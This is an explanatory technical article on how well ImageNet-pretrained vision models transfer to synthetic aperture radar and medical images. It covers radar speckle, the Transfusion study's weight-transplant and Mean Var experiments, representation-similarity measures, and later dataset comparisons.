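# How Well ImageNet-Pretrained Vision Models Transfer to Radar and Medical Imaging

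## Photographs, radar images and medical scans: what is being transferred

Transfer learning in computer vision means training a network on one collection of images and reusing its weights on another. The first collection is usually photographs, because they are plentiful and ordinary people can label them. The second can be almost any kind of image, such as chest X-rays, retinal images or radar images of ships. Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) described the practice in *Transfusion* as the de facto method in medical imaging, and by then research of this kind on eye disease had led to approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pretraining Linear-Time Foundation Models on Information-Thin SAR Images* that many of the leading radar models also start from photograph-trained weights.

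It is not obvious that a model pretrained on photographs should transfer to radar images or medical scans, since a camera records light, a radar times echoes, and an X-ray detector records the X-rays that pass through the body. Some experiments have found that pretraining on photographs helps and others have found that it doesn't. Much of the disagreement arises because studies use the same term for different measurements.

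### ImageNet and the backbone

The photographs used for pretraining nearly always come from ImageNet, which began in 2009 as an attempt to cover most English nouns with pictures. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings, gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines, and paid crowd workers to check them. By August 2014 the whole collection held 14,197,122 images under 21,841 concepts.

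"ImageNet" usually refers to a subset of the full dataset, the 1,000 categories fixed for a yearly recognition contest. The 2012 edition has 1,431,167 images. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts the validation set at 50,000 images and the test set at 100,000, which leaves 1,281,167 for training. Each photograph has one label. The labels name animals, plants, foods, tools and landscapes; *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016), an early study of transfer to CT scans, gives "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" as examples. None of the 1,000 categories is a kind of radar image or medical scan.

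The contest made the dataset famous in 2012, when the correct label was missing from the top five predictions of a convolutional network called AlexNet on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and later layers combine the responses of earlier ones. Vision transformers, the newer design, cut the image into square patches and combine information across all of them. In both designs, most of the weights are in the backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small final part, the head, turns the features into a score for each class. To reuse the network, an engineer removes the 1,000-class head and transfers the backbone, which still computes features in the way it learned from photographs.

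Pretraining can be supervised or self-supervised. In supervised pretraining, the network predicts each photograph's label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Self-supervised learning needs no labels, which makes it attractive for medicine and radar, where labelling takes an expert's time. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim et al., 2023) describes two common methods. One hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in. The other makes two altered copies of an image, by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to give both copies similar features. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3, which were trained on very large collections of mostly web images, mainly use the second method.

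### Adapting a backbone, from cheapest to dearest

A backbone has to be connected to the new classes before it can classify tumours or tanks. The ways of doing this differ greatly in how much of the network they change. *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025), a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, compares the main ones on a DINOv2 backbone with 86 million weights and counts how many weights each one trains.

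The method that needs the least computation is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which trains no weights. The engineer passes every labelled image through the frozen backbone and stores the features. For a new image, the classifier finds the stored features that point in the most similar direction and takes the label of the closest, or a vote among the closest few. This procedure cannot correct a backbone that does not already place images of the same class near each other.

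A linear probe also leaves the backbone frozen but trains a single layer on top of it. The score for a class is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. With 768 features and 40 classes that makes 768 × 40 + 40 = 30,760 weights, which is the 0.03 million in Inkawhich's count. A probe can ignore useless features and stress good ones, but it can only draw flat boundaries between classes. (A two-layer head can draw curved ones, for 1.24 million weights.)

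LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, reaches inside the backbone. Its inventors designed it for language models: *LoRA* (2021) reports that on GPT-3 it cut the number of trained weights by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. Take one weight matrix θ₀ with k rows and d columns. LoRA keeps it fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, θ_B with r columns and θ_A with r rows, where r is small. For an input x the layer then computes

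y = θ₀x + θ_Bθ_Ax

According to *BaLoRA* (2026), θ_B usually starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained network unchanged. After training, the engineer multiplies the thin matrices together and adds the result to θ₀, so the adapted model runs no slower than the original. A 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a correction of rank r = 3, the rank Inkawhich used, needs 3 × (768 + 768) = 4,608. His LoRA models train 1.35 million weights, about 1.24 million of them in a two-layer head.

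Full fine-tuning trains all of the network's weights, 87 million in this case. It takes the most computing, and a large network can memorise the examples in a small dataset. It can also overwrite the most of what the network learned from photographs, which matters when measuring how much the photographs contributed.

### How a radar image forms

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. A longer antenna gives finer detail, but NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* calculates that a satellite using a 5 cm wavelength would need an antenna about 4,250 m long to resolve 10 m on the ground. The satellite instead carries a short antenna and records echoes along its path, and a processor combines them as if one long antenna, the "synthetic aperture", had received them. In the standard strip-mapping mode, the resolution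 along the flight path is roughly half the length of the real antenna, according to *Spaceborne SAR Change Detection and Coherence Analysis for Maritime Port Monitoring* (2026).

The radar combines echoes coherently, meaning that it uses each echo's phase (where the wave is in its cycle) as well as its strength. A pixel is the sum of all the echoes that come back from the same distance and the same position along the track, and this summing causes most of the unusual features of radar images.

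The radar looks sideways and sorts echoes by how far they travelled. When the beam arrives at an angle θ from the vertical, the roof of a building of height h is closer to the radar than the foot of the wall by h cos θ. Each metre of flat ground adds sin θ metres of distance, so the image puts the roof h / tan θ too near the radar. This displacement is called layover. *SynSAR* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30 m roof at 35°, which lands about 43 m from the building's footprint. On the far side of the building, where no pulse arrives, the image has a black radar shadow, which on flat ground would be h tan θ long, or 21 m for the same building.

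Layover always falls on the side nearer the radar and shadow on the side farther away. Zhu, Montazeri and colleagues (2020) therefore warn in *Deep Learning Meets SAR* that rotation, a routine way to get more training images from a set of photographs, turns a radar image into one that no radar would produce. Inkawhich rotates radar images during pretraining, as do Wang and colleagues, and their models still do well, so the harm may be smaller than the physics suggests. However, neither study isolated the effect of rotation.

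Brightness in a radar image also differs from brightness in a photograph. Calm water looks black because it reflects the pulse away from the radar, and rough ground looks brighter because it scatters some of the pulse back. The brightest points come from corners, where two or three flat surfaces at right angles send the pulse straight back. Alaska Satellite Facility notes that buildings and bridges behave this way. A vehicle or a ship therefore tends to appear as a few bright points, called scattering centres, with little outline. In detailed images from the German satellite TerraSAR-X, Zhu and colleagues put the range between faintest and brightest at up to 90 dB, a factor of a billion in power, with most pixels near the dark end. Standard convolutional networks cannot handle such a range, so most researchers compress it before training, and how they compress it affects some of what the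 network finds.

### Speckle

Most patches of ground contain no corners. They contain a great many small things, such as leaves, stones and clods of earth, each of which returns a weak echo. Fracastoro, Magli and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Methods For Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Despeckling*, explain what happens next. The echoes travel slightly different distances, so their phases are effectively random. In one pixel they happen to reinforce each other and in the next they happen to cancel, though both pixels show the same field. The result is a grainy pattern called speckle. For a uniform area the usual model is

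X = R · N

where X is the measured intensity, R is what the ground really reflects and N is the speckle. In an image made from a single look, N follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. A processor can also average L independent looks at the same scene, and N then follows a Gamma distribution with density

p(n) = L^L · n^(L−1) · e^(−Ln) / Γ(L), for n ≥ 0

which has mean 1 and variance 1/L. The standard deviation of X is therefore R/√L.

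With one look (L = 1), the standard deviation equals the local mean. Even in a perfectly uniform field, about one pixel in ten then falls below a tenth of the true value, and one in twenty exceeds three times it. With four looks, the standard deviation falls to 50% of the mean, fewer than one pixel in a thousand falls below a tenth of the true value, and about one in 400 exceeds three times it. Reducing the standard deviation to 10% of the mean would take 100 looks, but the usual ways of obtaining extra looks from one pass blur the image in proportion to L.

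These percentages apply to intensity. Many radar products store amplitude, which is the square root of intensity. *A speckle filter for Sentinel-1 SAR Ground Range Detected data* (2021) notes that single-look speckle in amplitude follows a Rayleigh distribution. The spread in amplitude is about 52% of the mean for one look and 25% for four. The model also does not cover the bright corners, where one strong echo dominates the others. Speckle is not quite ordinary noise, since a second pass under identical conditions would reproduce it.

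Speckle multiplies the signal, and this is its most important property for transfer. A network trained on photographs typically detects an edge by subtracting the brightness on one side from that on the other. Under speckle, the random part of that difference grows with brightness, so the same filter responds strongly in bright areas where there is no edge and may miss a real boundary in dark ones. Radar engineers use the ratio of the two sides instead, and Zhu and colleagues point out that the first layer of a standard convolutional network cannot compute a ratio. Taking the logarithm of the image first helps because it turns ratios into differences, but a single layer still only approximates the best radar filters.

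### How far radar pixels are from photographs

While building a radar model called SARVim, Wang and colleagues compared 1.07 million radar images from 29 public datasets with greyscale versions of 4,952 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. In the most uniform blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, which appear to contain no features, the standard deviation was 0.32 of the mean in the radar images and 0.028 in the photographs, an elevenfold difference. Fine detail also makes up a larger share of the variation in the radar images.

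The figure of 0.32 is well below the 100% of the single-look model, as expected, because the datasets mix different numbers of looks and processing methods. Choosing the most uniform blocks also favours low values.

The same study measured the share of each image covered by labelled objects. The median was 1.7% across four radar detection datasets, ranging from 1.3% for a set of ships to 7.3% for a set of vehicles, compared with 38.6% in COCO. Part of this gap arises because COCO's annotators marked many more kinds of object, whereas a radar dataset of ships leaves the harbour unlabelled. The contrast holds for wide scenes, but several well-known radar recognition tests, including the vehicle set MSTAR, use small images already cropped around the target. Doing well on those tests does not show that a backbone can find a ship in 50 square kilometres of sea.

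### How medical images differ

Medical images raise different problems from radar images. Speckle mainly affects ultrasound, which is also a coherent method. Raghu and colleagues list the main differences between medical images and ImageNet photographs. An ImageNet photograph usually has one clear subject, while retinal photographs all show the same subject, and the diagnosis may depend on a few small red dots. These dots are swollen points in tiny blood vessels and an early sign of diabetic eye disease. In a chest X-ray, the sign of pneumonia may be a white patch in one part of a lung. The overall shape of the image, which helps distinguish a leopard from a vase, is nearly the same in sick and healthy people.

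Detecting small signs of disease requires large images. Raghu and colleagues used retinal photographs of 587 × 587 pixels, nearly seven times the area of the 224 × 224 input common for ImageNet networks. Shrinking an image removes detail. If an engineer reduces an X-ray from 2,000 pixels wide to 224, a mark nine pixels across shrinks to about one pixel.

Medical imaging tasks have far fewer classes than ImageNet's 1,000. Doctors grade diabetic eye disease in five steps, and chest X-ray datasets commonly label 5 to 14 findings. Medical datasets are also smaller, from a few thousand images to a couple of hundred thousand.

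Colour is another mismatch. An ImageNet network takes red, green and blue channels as input. Retinal photographs have colour, but X-rays, CT slices and most radar images have a single grey channel. The usual remedy is to copy the grey channel three times, as Inkawhich did with radar. This lets the network run, but a filter that learned to compare red with green now receives the same picture in both channels. It outputs almost nothing, so it contributes little until fine-tuning changes it.

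Each pixel in a CT slice measures how strongly the tissue absorbs X-rays, on a calibrated scale, so a particular shade of grey can distinguish fat from fluid. In a photograph, the shade of an object varies with the lighting. Pretraining on photographs therefore encourages a network to ignore overall brightness, which in CT could mean discarding information a radiologist would use.

Medical and radar studies also measure performance differently. Medical studies mostly report AUROC, the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose two patients with a disease score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5. Radar studies of target recognition mostly report accuracy, where guessing among 40 equally common classes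 gives 2.5%, so a score of 60% in one field can't be compared directly with 60% in the other.

### Four meanings of "poor transfer"

With these pieces in place, the complaint that ImageNet models "transfer poorly" turns out to cover four separate comparisons.

1. **Frozen features against a usable score.** The backbone stays as it is, a simple classifier goes on top, and the accuracy is too low to be of use.
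2. **Pretrained weights against random weights.** Two copies of one network train on the same target images, one from ImageNet weights and one from random initialisation, and they finish close together.
3. **ImageNet against in-domain pretraining.** A backbone that learned from chest X-rays or radar images beats one that learned from photographs.
4. **Behaviour under distribution shift.** The finished model does well on test images that resemble its training data, then loses accuracy when the hospital, the scanner, the viewing angle or the background changes.

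These four measure different things. Frozen features can fail on a task even when the same weights are an excellent starting point for fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may need to change them only a little. Balestriero and colleagues report the argument that linear-probe scores are uncorrelated with scores after fine-tuning. The type of pretraining also matters. Backbones that learned by filling in hidden patches tend to do badly when frozen and well when fine-tuned, so the two methods can rank models in opposite orders.

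A small gain over random weights is also ambiguous. The network may have learned nothing relevant from the photographs, or the target dataset may have been large enough to teach it everything from scratch. In the second case, the result is not a reliable guide for a hospital with 500 images.

Comparisons with in-domain pretraining are easy to misread because many in-domain models did not start from random weights. *SARMAE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began its radar pretraining from ImageNet weights, and Inkawhich began his from the web-trained DINOv2. When such a model outperforms one pretrained only on photographs, the comparison shows that adding radar pretraining helped, but not whether the photographs were needed. ImageNet weights can also perform worse than in-domain weights and still be far better than random ones.

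Distribution shift is the hardest of the four to infer from the others, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as a marking that one hospital prints on its X-rays, will do well on such a test. Inkawhich's radar experiments show how much the answers can differ for a single backbone. Off-the-shelf DINOv2 does poorly at telling vehicle types apart by nearest neighbours, gets nearly all of them right after LoRA fine-tuning, and then loses most of that accuracy when it is trained on vehicles against plain backgrounds and tested on vehicles against cluttered ones.

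## The 2019 study that found little benefit for eye and chest images

Before 2019, few people had measured how much ImageNet weights helped medical networks. *Transfusion*, by Raghu and colleagues at Google and Cornell University, compared networks trained from ImageNet weights with the same networks trained from random weights on the same images. The two versions performed almost equally well. Much of the later dispute about ImageNet and medicine is over how widely that result applies.

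### Six networks and two kinds of scan

One dataset had about 250,000 retinal photographs for training and 70,000 for testing, each graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic eye disease. The networks learned to predict the grade, and the team then computed the AUROC for separating patients at grade 3 or above, who need to see a specialist, from the rest. The other dataset was CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The networks trained on about 223,000 of these to recognise five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

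Two of the six networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, were standard ImageNet designs with more than 20 million weights each. The team built the other four by repeating a simple unit four or five times. Each unit consisted of a convolution, a step that rescales its outputs (batch normalisation) and a step that sets negative values to zero. The largest of these four networks had less than 40% as many weights as ResNet-50. The team pretrained the small networks on ImageNet too, so that every design could start from either pretrained or random weights.

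The team ran each combination three times. They did not tune the training settings to individual models, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves open whether randomly initialized models would have done better with settings tuned for them.

### Nearly equal scores

On the retinal photographs, ResNet-50 scored 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. For every 1,000 pairs of photographs, each with one patient who needs a referral and one who doesn't, the network ranks three more pairs correctly when it starts from ImageNet weights. The smallest network scored 95.8% from either start, less than a point behind ResNet-50, which is many times its size. Results on the chest X-rays were similar.

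The small networks were far worse than ResNet-50 at classifying ImageNet photographs, so accuracy on photographs was a poor predictor of accuracy on retinal images. Ke, Ellsworth and colleagues (2021), in *CheXtransfer*, later tested this with 16 convolutional networks on CheXpert. The rank correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its chest X-ray score was 0.06, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship.

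On the retinal task, ResNet-50 ended with a slightly higher score when it started from ImageNet weights, and it reached a good score in far fewer training steps. An engineer who can download the weights for free still has a reason to use them.

The gap was also larger for some findings than the average. In a first version of the paper, the team trained a network called DenseNet-121 on another chest dataset, ChestX-ray14, which has labels for 14 findings. Averaged over all 14, the ImageNet start scored 84.3% and the random start 82.8%, a gap five times that of ResNet-50 on retinas. For lung nodules, which are small round spots, the scores were 79.3% and 73.9%, a gap of 5.4 points. Emphysema and hernia each showed a gap of about three points, while for an enlarged heart the random start was slightly ahead. Errors in the dataset's labels may have caused some of this variation, as the team suspected,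 but a 5.4-point gap would not be negligible to a radiologist looking for nodules.

### How much the size of the dataset matters

Both main datasets are large by medical standards, so Raghu and colleagues repeated the retinal experiment with only 5,000 training images. ResNet-50 scored 92.2% from random weights and 94.6% from ImageNet weights, while the small networks barely gained. For ResNet-50, the improvement meant ranking 54 of the 1,000 pairs wrongly instead of 78.

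An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, complained in a published report that the study had not looked closely enough at datasets this small (NeurIPS, 2019). The study also tested only classification, not tasks such as tracing the outline of a tumour. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues, 2022), which compares results across five datasets, describes the 2019 result as an isolated case that arises with convolutional networks on large datasets unlike ImageNet.

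An experiment in the first version of the paper helps interpret the small gain. The team pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Both datasets contain tiny everyday photographs from the same larger collection, so CIFAR-100 should be about as relevant to CIFAR-10 as pretraining data can be. With a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images, pretraining raised accuracy from 73.3% to 82.6%. With all of them, the pretrained network reached 94.9% and the randomly initialized network reached 95.3%.

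The gain from pretraining disappeared here even though the two sets of images were of the same kind. The very small gain with 250,000 retinal photographs is therefore weak evidence that a network can learn nothing useful about retinas from ordinary photographs.

### Comparing what two networks have learned

Two networks with equal scores may have learned the same features or quite different ones. Comparing them neuron by neuron doesn't work, because a single neuron in one network may correspond to a mixture of several in the other. The team instead used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an old statistical method that *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) had adapted to neural networks.

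The method represents each neuron by the list of outputs it gives over a fixed set of images. A layer of one network is then a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron, and the matching layer of the other network is a table Y. In the SVCCA version, the analyst first discards the directions in which the outputs hardly vary, keeping enough to explain 99% of the variance. CCA then looks for the weighted sum of X's columns and the weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate most strongly with each other:

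ρ₁ = max corr(Xa₁, Yb₁)

It repeats the search for ρ₂, ρ₃ and so on, each time requiring the new sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same network. The similarity of the two layers is the average of these correlations, which lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a layer has two neurons whose outputs, p and q, are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and a layer in another network has two neurons that output p + q and p − q. No neuron in the first layer has a correlation above 0.71, in absolute value, with any neuron in the second. But the two layers hold the same information in different arrangements, since half the sum of the second pair is p and half the difference is q. CCA therefore finds two perfect correlations and gives a similarity of 1.

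The team applied this to the upper layers of networks trained on the medical images. In the large networks, features learned from two random starts were more similar to each other than to features learned from an ImageNet start. ImageNet pretraining had therefore affected the features, even though the scores were nearly equal. The difference was less clear in the small networks, and one of the NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that two of those four networks did not fit the pattern.

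Raghu and colleagues also used CCA to compare each layer before and after fine-tuning. ResNet-50 has an initial convolution followed by four blocks of layers. In the first two blocks, ImageNet features changed less during training than random ones did. In the last two, features changed about equally whichever initialization was used. They inferred that the network reuses ImageNet features mainly in its lowest layers, and conjectured that the upper ImageNet layers behave much like random filters when first applied to retinal images.

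There are good reasons to be cautious about these similarity scores. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) tested CCA on ten copies of one network trained from different random starts. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one in the same position. Average CCA correlation identified that layer 1.4% of the time. SVCCA's version of the average did so 9.9% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among ten layers. An alternative called centred kernel alignment (CKA), which gives more weight to the directions in which outputs vary most, identified it 99.3% of the time.

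*Transfusion* did not use CCA to match layers, so this failure doesn't refute its findings. But one of them did not reappear when a member of the same team used a different measure, CKA. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020), Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang trained ResNet-50 on CheXpert from random and ImageNet starts. In the last block, two networks with random starts had a CKA similarity of 0.04, while a network with a random start and one with an ImageNet start had 0.08. Both values are tiny, and their order is the reverse of what CCA had shown. CKA isn't conclusive either, since *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, found none that did well on all its tests.

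Another difficulty is that a layer can stay the same during fine-tuning without being useful. *Revisiting Hidden Representations in Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Juodelyte, Jiménez-Sánchez and Cheplygina, 2023) applied the CCA method to seven medical tasks and found that similarity before and after fine-tuning did not correlate with the improvement in performance. Early ImageNet features may stay the same simply because the new task does not require them to change.

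### Transplanting layers

Stronger evidence comes from experiments that varied the network's starting weights. The team used a method they called weight transfusion: they copied ImageNet weights into the network up to a chosen layer, set the rest at random, and trained the whole network on retinal photographs. By moving the chosen layer up one stage at a time, they could see which layers' ImageNet weights made training faster.

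Most of the training speedup came from the pretrained weights in the lowest layers. In the first version's experiments, ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights only through its second block trained as fast as ResNet-50 with all the ImageNet weights. Those first two blocks hold only about 6% of the backbone's weights. Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by perturbing a trained network's weights one part at a time. The upper layers were more sensitive, which they took as a sign that general, reusable features are near the input.

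If the upper ImageNet weights contribute so little, an engineer can redesign that part of the network. The team kept the pretrained weights up to the second block, halved the number of channels in the last two blocks and initialized those blocks randomly. *Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging* (Raghu and Zhang, 2019), a summary for general readers, reports that this smaller network matched full transfer in speed and performance. The same network trained much more slowly when all its weights were random, so its smaller size alone did not explain the gain.

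The team then reduced the transplant to the first layer. A network trained on photographs nearly always develops Gabor filters there, which respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and direction. A Gabor filter is a wave that fades out away from its centre:

g(x, y) = exp(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πf(x cos θ + y sin θ))

Here f sets how closely the stripes are spaced, θ their direction and σ the size of the patch. Many researchers had assumed that any network trained on images would learn such filters, partly because human vision has something similar. Raghu and colleagues found none in the networks they trained from random weights on retinal images and chest X-rays.

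They next generated Gabor filters from the formula, scaled them to the size of the learned ones, put them in the first layer and left every other layer random. Training sped up considerably, so an engineer can reproduce part of what ImageNet supplies with a few lines of code, without using any photographs. Gabor filters are evidently not necessary for reading a retina, since networks that never learned them reached almost the same score.

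The paper's appendix also reports tests of frozen features, in which the lower layers keep their starting weights and only the layers above them are trained. Frozen ImageNet layers did much better than frozen random ones on retinal images, and the gap was considerably smaller on chest X-rays. Given enough images, training can correct poor starting weights, but only in layers that aren't frozen. The ImageNet features therefore carried information about retinas, but full training on a large dataset had made it redundant.

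### Keeping the scale and destroying the features

ImageNet weights differ from random ones in scale as well as arrangement. Engineers usually draw random weights from a normal distribution with mean zero and a variance that depends only on the widths of the layers. One popular choice of variance is 2 / (n_in + n_out), where n_in and n_out are the numbers of neurons on either side of the weights. Pretraining gives each layer's weights a scale suited to ImageNet training. A better scale might speed up learning on retinal images even if the pretrained features were useless.

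To test this, the team invented the Mean Var initialisation. For each layer l, they computed the mean μ_l and variance σ_l² of the ImageNet weights, and then drew every new weight independently:

w ~ N(μ_l, σ_l²)

The new layer's weights have the same average and spread as the pretrained layer's, but its filters are noise, so any advantage over an ordinary random start must come from the scale of the weights.

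Mean Var trained much faster than the ordinary random start, though not as fast as the real ImageNet weights. The first version of the paper also reports a test in which the ImageNet weights were shuffled within the network, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. The shuffled weights trained no faster than Mean Var. The exact shape of the distribution therefore seems not to matter, and the remaining advantage of real ImageNet weights probably comes from the features formed by their arrangement.

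With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3% from an ordinary random start, 94.4% from Mean Var and 94.8% from full ImageNet weights. Full pretraining therefore added 1.5 points, and Mean Var added 1.1. The scale of the pretrained weights alone accounts for 73% of the benefit, and the learned features account for at most 0.4 points.

It is tempting to conclude that three-quarters of transfer learning is a matter of scale. The other experiments in the two versions of the paper give quite different shares:

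| Task | Random start | Mean Var | Pretrained weights | Share of the gain from scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina, 10,000 images | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 73% |
| Retina, 50,000 images | 95.5% | 95.6% | 95.9% | 25% |
| ChestX-ray14, average of 14 findings | 82.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10, a tenth of the training images | 73.3% | 77.4% | 82.6% | 44% |

The last row gives accuracy after pretraining on CIFAR-100, and the others give AUROC after pretraining on ImageNet. The 25% is especially uncertain because the gain at 50,000 images is only 0.4 points and repeated runs varied by about 0.1. The CIFAR-10 row is more reliable because its differences are several points, and the features contributed more than half of the gain there. Scale clearly matters, but the 73% share is for one network on one task.

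Neyshabur and colleagues found independent evidence that ImageNet weights can help even without visual features. They cut sketches, clip art and photographs into blocks and shuffled the blocks, going down to single pixels, which preserves the pixel values but destroys every visual feature. Networks with ImageNet weights still learned the shuffled images much faster than networks with random weights. For clip art and photographs, however, the relative advantage of ImageNet weights in final accuracy shrank as the blocks got smaller, as expected if part of the benefit comes from features.

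Matching the scale of pretrained weights helps less in some tasks. Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk (2026), in *From Natural Images to Medical Scans*, trained networks to generate CT and MRI images. Starting from ImageNet weights improved a standard measure of image quality by 21% to 34% in models that work directly on pixels. Weights redrawn to match the ImageNet mean and variance, the same idea as Mean Var, did not recover the benefit. The two findings can both be right, because generating a scan requires a network to produce realistic structure at every point, which is harder than choosing a grade from 1 to 5.

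### Does the size of the network explain the gain?

Raghu and colleagues used network size to explain why pretraining helped ResNet-50 at 5,000 images but hardly helped the small networks. A large network has far more weights than it needs for a simple medical task, and its weights and features change relatively little during training, so a good starting point helps it more. A small network has to change a great deal to fit the data and loses most of what it learned from ImageNet. On this view, some of the apparent benefit of ImageNet pretraining comes from using a network that is too big for the dataset.

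The evidence for this was mixed from the start. A NeurIPS reviewer could not see in the paper's graphs that larger networks consistently changed less during training than smaller ones. The team's reply satisfied the reviewer, but the strongest support is still the 5,000-image result, which comes from only a few networks and one disease.

Ke and colleagues found the opposite relationship on the full CheXpert dataset, where smaller networks gained more from ImageNet weights. The rank correlation between the number of parameters and the gain was −0.72. MobileNetV2, with 2.2 million parameters, improved by 4.0 points of AUROC, while Inception-v4, with 42.7 million, lost 0.2. They confirmed that ImageNet weights did not help ResNet-50 or Inception-v3, the two standard networks in *Transfusion*, but 12 of the 16 networks they tested did improve. The average gain across all 16 was about 1.5 points.

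A null result for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 is therefore weak evidence about other convolutional networks, even on the same X-rays. It is less clear what the −0.72 means for the explanation based on size. Ke and colleagues trained for only three passes through the data, which may have favoured ImageNet weights because they speed up training. They also used the whole dataset, whereas the difference between large and small networks in *Transfusion* appeared with 5,000 images. MobileNetV2 is small, but its design is very different from the Google team's small networks, which stack four or five simple units.

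Size did not predict the gain even within a single family of designs. DenseNet-201 has 2.6 times as many weights as DenseNet-121, but its gain from pretraining was only 0.2 points larger. Ke and colleagues did not explain the overall pattern, but their results suggest that a network's gain from ImageNet depends on its design at least as much as on its number of weights.

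## When ImageNet weights do help: five medical datasets compared

Raghu and colleagues had tested only convolutional networks, mostly with more than 200,000 training images. Three years later, Matsoukas and colleagues added vision transformers, smaller datasets and other kinds of medical images. They compared four networks on five datasets. In all 20 combinations, the network scored higher when it started from ImageNet weights than from random ones, but the gain ranged from 0.002 to 0.248.

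### Five datasets, four networks, three starting points

The smallest dataset, APTOS 2019, has 3,662 retinal photographs, which the network sorts into five grades of diabetic eye disease. CBIS-DDSM has 10,239 mammograms, in which the network looks for masses, and ISIC 2019 has 25,331 close-up photographs of skin lesions in nine diagnostic classes. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays, and PatchCamelyon has 327,680 small pieces of microscope images of lymph nodes, each either cancerous or normal. The team trained on 80% of each dataset except APTOS, where it used 70%, or about 2,560 images.

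The 2019 study also used two of the four networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. The other two, DeiT-S and Swin-T, are transformers. In DeiT-S, every image patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first layer on. Swin-T limits this exchange to small windows and merges patches in stages, which makes it more like a convolutional network. All four have between 22 and 29 million weights, so differences in size should not explain much of the variation in their results.

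Each network started from full ImageNet weights, from an ordinary random initialisation, or from "statistics only", the Mean Var idea from 2019, which keeps only the scale of the pretrained weights. The team repeated each run five times and searched for suitable learning rates. The rate chosen for the random start was three times higher than for the other two. A poor learning rate is also unlikely to explain the gains in transformers, because in *IViT* (2026) a transformer for skin disease did better from ImageNet weights than from random ones at every learning rate tried.

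The five datasets use three different metrics, so their scores are not all on the same scale. The mammogram, chest X-ray and lymph node datasets use AUROC. The skin lesion dataset uses recall, the share of true cases that the network finds. The retinal dataset uses quadratic-weighted kappa, which measures agreement with the doctors' grades beyond what chance would produce. Kappa weights each error by the square of its size, so a mistake of two grades counts four times as much as a mistake of one.

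### A rough distance from ImageNet

The team also wanted to know whether transfer works better on images that resemble photographs. They measured resemblance with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* to judge computer-generated images. The method passes two sets of images through an ImageNet-trained Inception-v3 and records 2,048 features for each image. It then describes each set by the mean of its features, m, and their covariance matrix, C, which records how much each feature varies and how pairs of features vary together. The distance is

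FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in one set, and mean 5 and standard deviation 3 in the other, the FID is 3² + 2² = 13. Two sets with the same means and covariances have an FID of zero.

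By this measure, the skin photographs are closest to ImageNet, at 141, followed by mammograms at 155, retinal photographs at 160, chest X-rays at 181 and lymph nodes at 202. Mammograms are closer to ImageNet than the retinal and lymph node images are, which is a little odd because mammograms are grey X-ray images, while the other two record visible light in colour.

Matsoukas and colleagues acknowledge that FID may be an imperfect measure of distance between datasets. One problem is that small samples tend to inflate it. The retinal dataset has 3,662 images, not many more than the number of features, whereas Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images. The retinal dataset's FID of 160 may therefore overstate its distance from ImageNet.

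A more serious problem is that Inception-v3 learned its features to separate ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and its training didn't require them to capture anything else. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) mapped which parts of generated portraits affected FID most. ImageNet has no class for people, and the most influential regions were typically outside the face, on objects such as seat belts and bow ties. The team also lowered FID by about 10% just by selecting generated images so that Inception-v3 gave them the same mix of ImageNet labels as the real ones. A mammogram fits none of the 1,000 classes, so FID could easily miss a difference that matters to a radiologist or exaggerate one that doesn't.

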